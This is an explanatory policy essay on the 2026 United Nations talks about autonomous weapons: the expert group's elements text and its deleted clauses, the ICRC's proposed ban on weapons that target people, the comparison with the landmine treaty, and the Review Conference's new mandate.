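The responsibility gap grows mainly when a drone replaces a soldier who would have seen a person raise their hands to surrender. A rifleman twenty metres away would either have held his fire or committed a war crime. If a drone kills the person instead, it is possible that nobody has committed a crime. However, drones do not kill prisoners out of revenge, so an army that used them could commit fewer war crimes and still leave more of its victims' families with nobody to prosecute.

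## What rules are states making for delegated targeting?

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 but have not made a binding rule about them. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on a text that mostly restates existing law. In November the full membership decided to spend two more years on it, without settling whether the result will be binding. The ICRC has proposed two rules that would go further and keep autonomous weapons away from people, so the software would rarely have to judge anyone.

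### The Convention and its expert group

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its restrictions on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers are in five attached protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts.

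From 2024 to 2026 the group's task, in the words of a United Nations (2025) report, was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. Delegations could therefore argue over the wording of rules without agreeing that the rules would ever bind them. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft report in July 2026, and the group adopted a much-altered version on 4 September. (It was really the early hours of the 5th, because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock".)

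### What the elements require

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons that the elements cover. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier version from December, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. On the last day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that only a weapon's capability matters, not what its designers meant it for. Under that reading, an army could not exempt an armed drone from the rules by calling it a surveillance aircraft.

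The chair also explained that the description still covers a weapon if its users have chosen only a general class of target, such as enemy infantry. It apparently doesn't cover a weapon whose users have picked out a specific group themselves, such as "a particular formation". It therefore covers a drone that attacks any soldiers it finds in a wood, but may not cover one that an officer sends after a platoon already spotted there. This distinction is odd where surrender is concerned, because the platoon can surrender while the drone is on its way.

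Paragraphs 31 to 34 contain the prohibitions. The December version forbids autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, and any use whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also forbids directing autonomous weapons at civilians. All of this is already unlawful with any weapon. That version doesn't mention surrender or wounds, so protection for people who are *hors de combat* depends on its general requirement to obey the law of armed conflict.

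A drone that ignores raised hands would not be unlawful in itself under these paragraphs, because an army could lawfully send it against an unmanned radar. But the rule about anticipating effects arguably forbids launching the drone if the commander can foresee that it will strike people who have surrendered and has no way to prevent this. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) links this rule to the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, which protects civilians rather than surrendering soldiers. A government could therefore read the rule narrowly, as protecting only civilians.

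The December version also told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed this paragraph the day before the text was due. He explained in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. It moved the later paragraphs up by one, and the paragraph numbers here follow the July draft.

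Bonnie Docherty's statement in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the main components of paragraph 36, which concerns human judgement and control. A responsible chain of command must ensure that a human can assess whether the law allows the attack. Users must restrict the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements. Only a human may change the targets or the mission, and somebody must be able to deactivate the weapon.

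These measures are more relevant to surrender than the prohibitions are, because a time limit shortens the period in which a target can become a protected person. Using the invented figures from earlier, the chance that a given soldier has become protected would be 1 percent with a 30-minute limit, compared with 38 percent with a 24-hour limit. But the December version doesn't specify how long the limit should be, so an army that let its drones hunt for 24 hours could still say it had set one.

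Paragraphs 38 and 39 deal with testing. According to the ICRC, the July draft required tests in realistic and variable conditions, and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. These paragraphs were the natural place for a state to demand published error rates for surrender recognition.

That requirement was removed from the adopted text. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the text contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. References to ethics and to the design and development of weapons were also removed. When the chair presented the result a week later, he described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That condition is much weaker, because an army could meet it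 even if it knew that its drone failed to recognize one in five surrenders.

### The last night of the talks

According to Ifeng's *US and Russia Reported to Have Weakened Safety Clauses in UN Talks on AI Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* report of 26 September, American and Russian diplomats pressed for deletions from the text on the final day, in a closed meeting with the UN's cameras off and no civil society observers present. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and the changes came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. One deleted provision, which IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also highlights, required humans to review the targets that AI had selected.

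Read literally, that provision would have ruled out any weapon that picks a target after losing contact with its operator, which may be why it met such resistance. It would not have guaranteed much alone, since human approval apparently did little to protect the school in Minab. Without it, the text keeps the principle of human judgement but drops a specific point at which a person had to exercise it. Several of the deleted provisions resembled the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which President Trump had ordered officials to revise in June.

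The remaining text is not binding. Before it was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that accepting the text did not mean accepting these duties as customary law. In its view, the references to human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Human Rights Watch still considers the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations, because the text affirms that the law cannot be followed without human control and judgement.

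### Two rules to keep machines away from people

The ICRC supported the July draft as a starting point but wanted two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.

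Under the ban, software would never have to decide whether a man is a combatant, has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, because it could not target him whatever the answer. Soldiers could still attack him with a rifle or a piloted drone, but they would have to make those judgements themselves. The ban's wording would not prohibit a weapon from detecting people in order to hold fire.

The limit to military objects also prevents mistakes that arise when a target stops being military before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is back in purely civilian use when the strike comes. A weapon that may attack only tanks and similar objects does not have to identify who is on the bus. The December version contained a looser clause restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", but the July draft left it out.

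The ban adds to the limit because lawyers often count enemy soldiers, as well as objects, as military objectives. Without the ban, a state could argue that the limit allows autonomous weapons to target soldiers. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

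The table applies each proposal separately to weapons and software discussed earlier. "Allowed" means only that the proposal in question would not forbid the use, and existing law would still apply.

| | Ban on targeting people | Limit to objects military by nature |
|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut drones that attack "everything" they see | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Drone that looks for a propane tank at a petrol station | Allowed | Prohibited |
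| Drone that hunts tanks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Allowed | Allowed |
| Piloted drone, or software that lists targets for officers | Not covered | Not covered |

Neither rule stops a tank-hunting drone from attacking a tank whose crew is surrendering. Suppose the crew signals this by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and sitting on top. The ban does not apply, because the tank, not the people on it, triggers the drone. The limit permits the attack, because a tank remains military by nature after its crew has surrendered. Article 41 still protects the crew, so somebody has to make sure that the drone does not kill them.

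An army could reduce the danger by programming the drone to strike only tanks that are moving or firing. This would spare a crew sitting on a stationary tank, but also a tank waiting in ambush. Software could probably also learn to recognise a reversed turret, as Sparrow suggested. A wounded driver trapped in a disabled tank would be much harder to detect. The proposals therefore remove most of the need to judge people, but someone must still judge those inside the target.

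The ban also would not improve the judgement of the people who took over from the software. An officer could still approve names from a system like Lavender in 20 seconds each, because neither proposal covers decision support. If the enemy jammed the link to a piloted drone, the ban would prohibit the drone from attacking infantry on its own. This is the ban's main military disadvantage, and it would affect an army under heavy jamming every day.

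### The comparison with landmines

The wording of the ICRC's ban closely follows the 1997 treaty prohibiting anti-personnel mines. That treaty prohibits mines set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact, whoever the person is, rather than requiring mines that can distinguish soldiers from civilians. It still allows mines designed for vehicles and devices that a soldier detonates by hand while watching the path. The ICRC would draw almost the same line for autonomous weapons, leaving tank-hunting weapons and remotely piloted ones outside the ban.

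Autonomous weapons differ from mines in ways that weaken the comparison. Software may learn to recognise a surrender, which a pressure plate never will. Mines also keep killing farmers for decades after a war, whereas a small drone's battery runs out within about an hour. By 1997 campaigners could point to a long record of people who had lost legs to mines, but the case against autonomous weapons still rests largely on the harm they are likely to do.

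The new ban would also be harder to check. Anti-personnel mines are a distinct type of weapon that an army can count and destroy, but the same drone might attack tanks one day and soldiers the next if somebody changes its target list. The ICRC partly allows for this by covering weapons "designed or used" against people, whereas the mine treaty refers only to design. But if a drone keeps no record of its settings, a state could deny having used it against people, and the wreckage might not prove otherwise.

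More than 160 states joined the mine treaty, although the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia. States might also come under pressure to leave a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, particularly if a neighbour outside the ban was using them.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

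The parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 for the Convention's Seventh Review Conference to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. A proposal to negotiate one by 2028 had majority support early in the week.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. Løvold favours a treaty, and parts of the account are second-hand. Supporters of legal rules gave up "protocol" in stages, until the text referred only to "an instrument". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and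 restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The expert group now has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only at the end whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

The verb may matter less than the dispute over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted one five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, while the mandate on autonomous weapons specifies only an instrument. Dropping the word "protocol" is therefore more serious, because a state that wants no binding rules can take part for two years and then refuse to make the result binding.

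Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's count from halfway through the conference. Jurist describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The campaign also told Newsweek that 130 countries support a binding instrument and about a dozen, including the United States, Russia and Israel, oppose one. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states ready to move to negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties. These counts measure different degrees of commitment, but even the smallest includes a majority of the parties.

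That majority has other options. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of the parties, currently 65, can call a conference on a new protocol. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties ready to move to negotiations. But the article requires states to adopt a protocol the same way they adopted the Convention, which was by consensus, so Russia could try to block it there too. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the Convention, as opponents of landmines did in 1996 after its parties had agreed only to restrict mines. They would then get a stronger text sooner, but probably without the countries furthest ahead in building these weapons.

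Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. On 3 December it renewed its call for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons in a blog post, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

### Is existing law enough?

Russia gave its reasons in September, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It holds that the law of armed conflict already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm from war. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose its form. In November the United States argued for voluntary norms instead of a treaty.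 China and Britain have been less explicit. In September both welcomed the experts' report and asked for a next step that could win wide agreement.

The opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already protects surrendering soldiers, because Article 41 applies to a drone strike as it does to a rifle shot. Russia's claim about reducing harm is still a prediction, since no army has published figures showing that its software recognises surrender. If the claim turns out to be true, a permanent ban would forbid a weapon that spared more people than soldiers do.

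Existing law is less helpful to a commander deciding whether to launch. Governments and lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, how much risk of striking protected people is acceptable, and whether a human must judge each target. One army could consider a drone launch against a trench lawful while another considered the same launch a violation. Austria warned in September against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". If each state also chooses its own form of human control, as Russia proposes, those disagreements will continue.

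A treaty would not necessarily end it. If the treaty only repeats that commanders must obey the law and exercise appropriate judgement, both armies will sign it and go on as before. The ICRC's ban would be harder to evade through interpretation, because an inspector with access to the drone's software could check whether its target list includes people.
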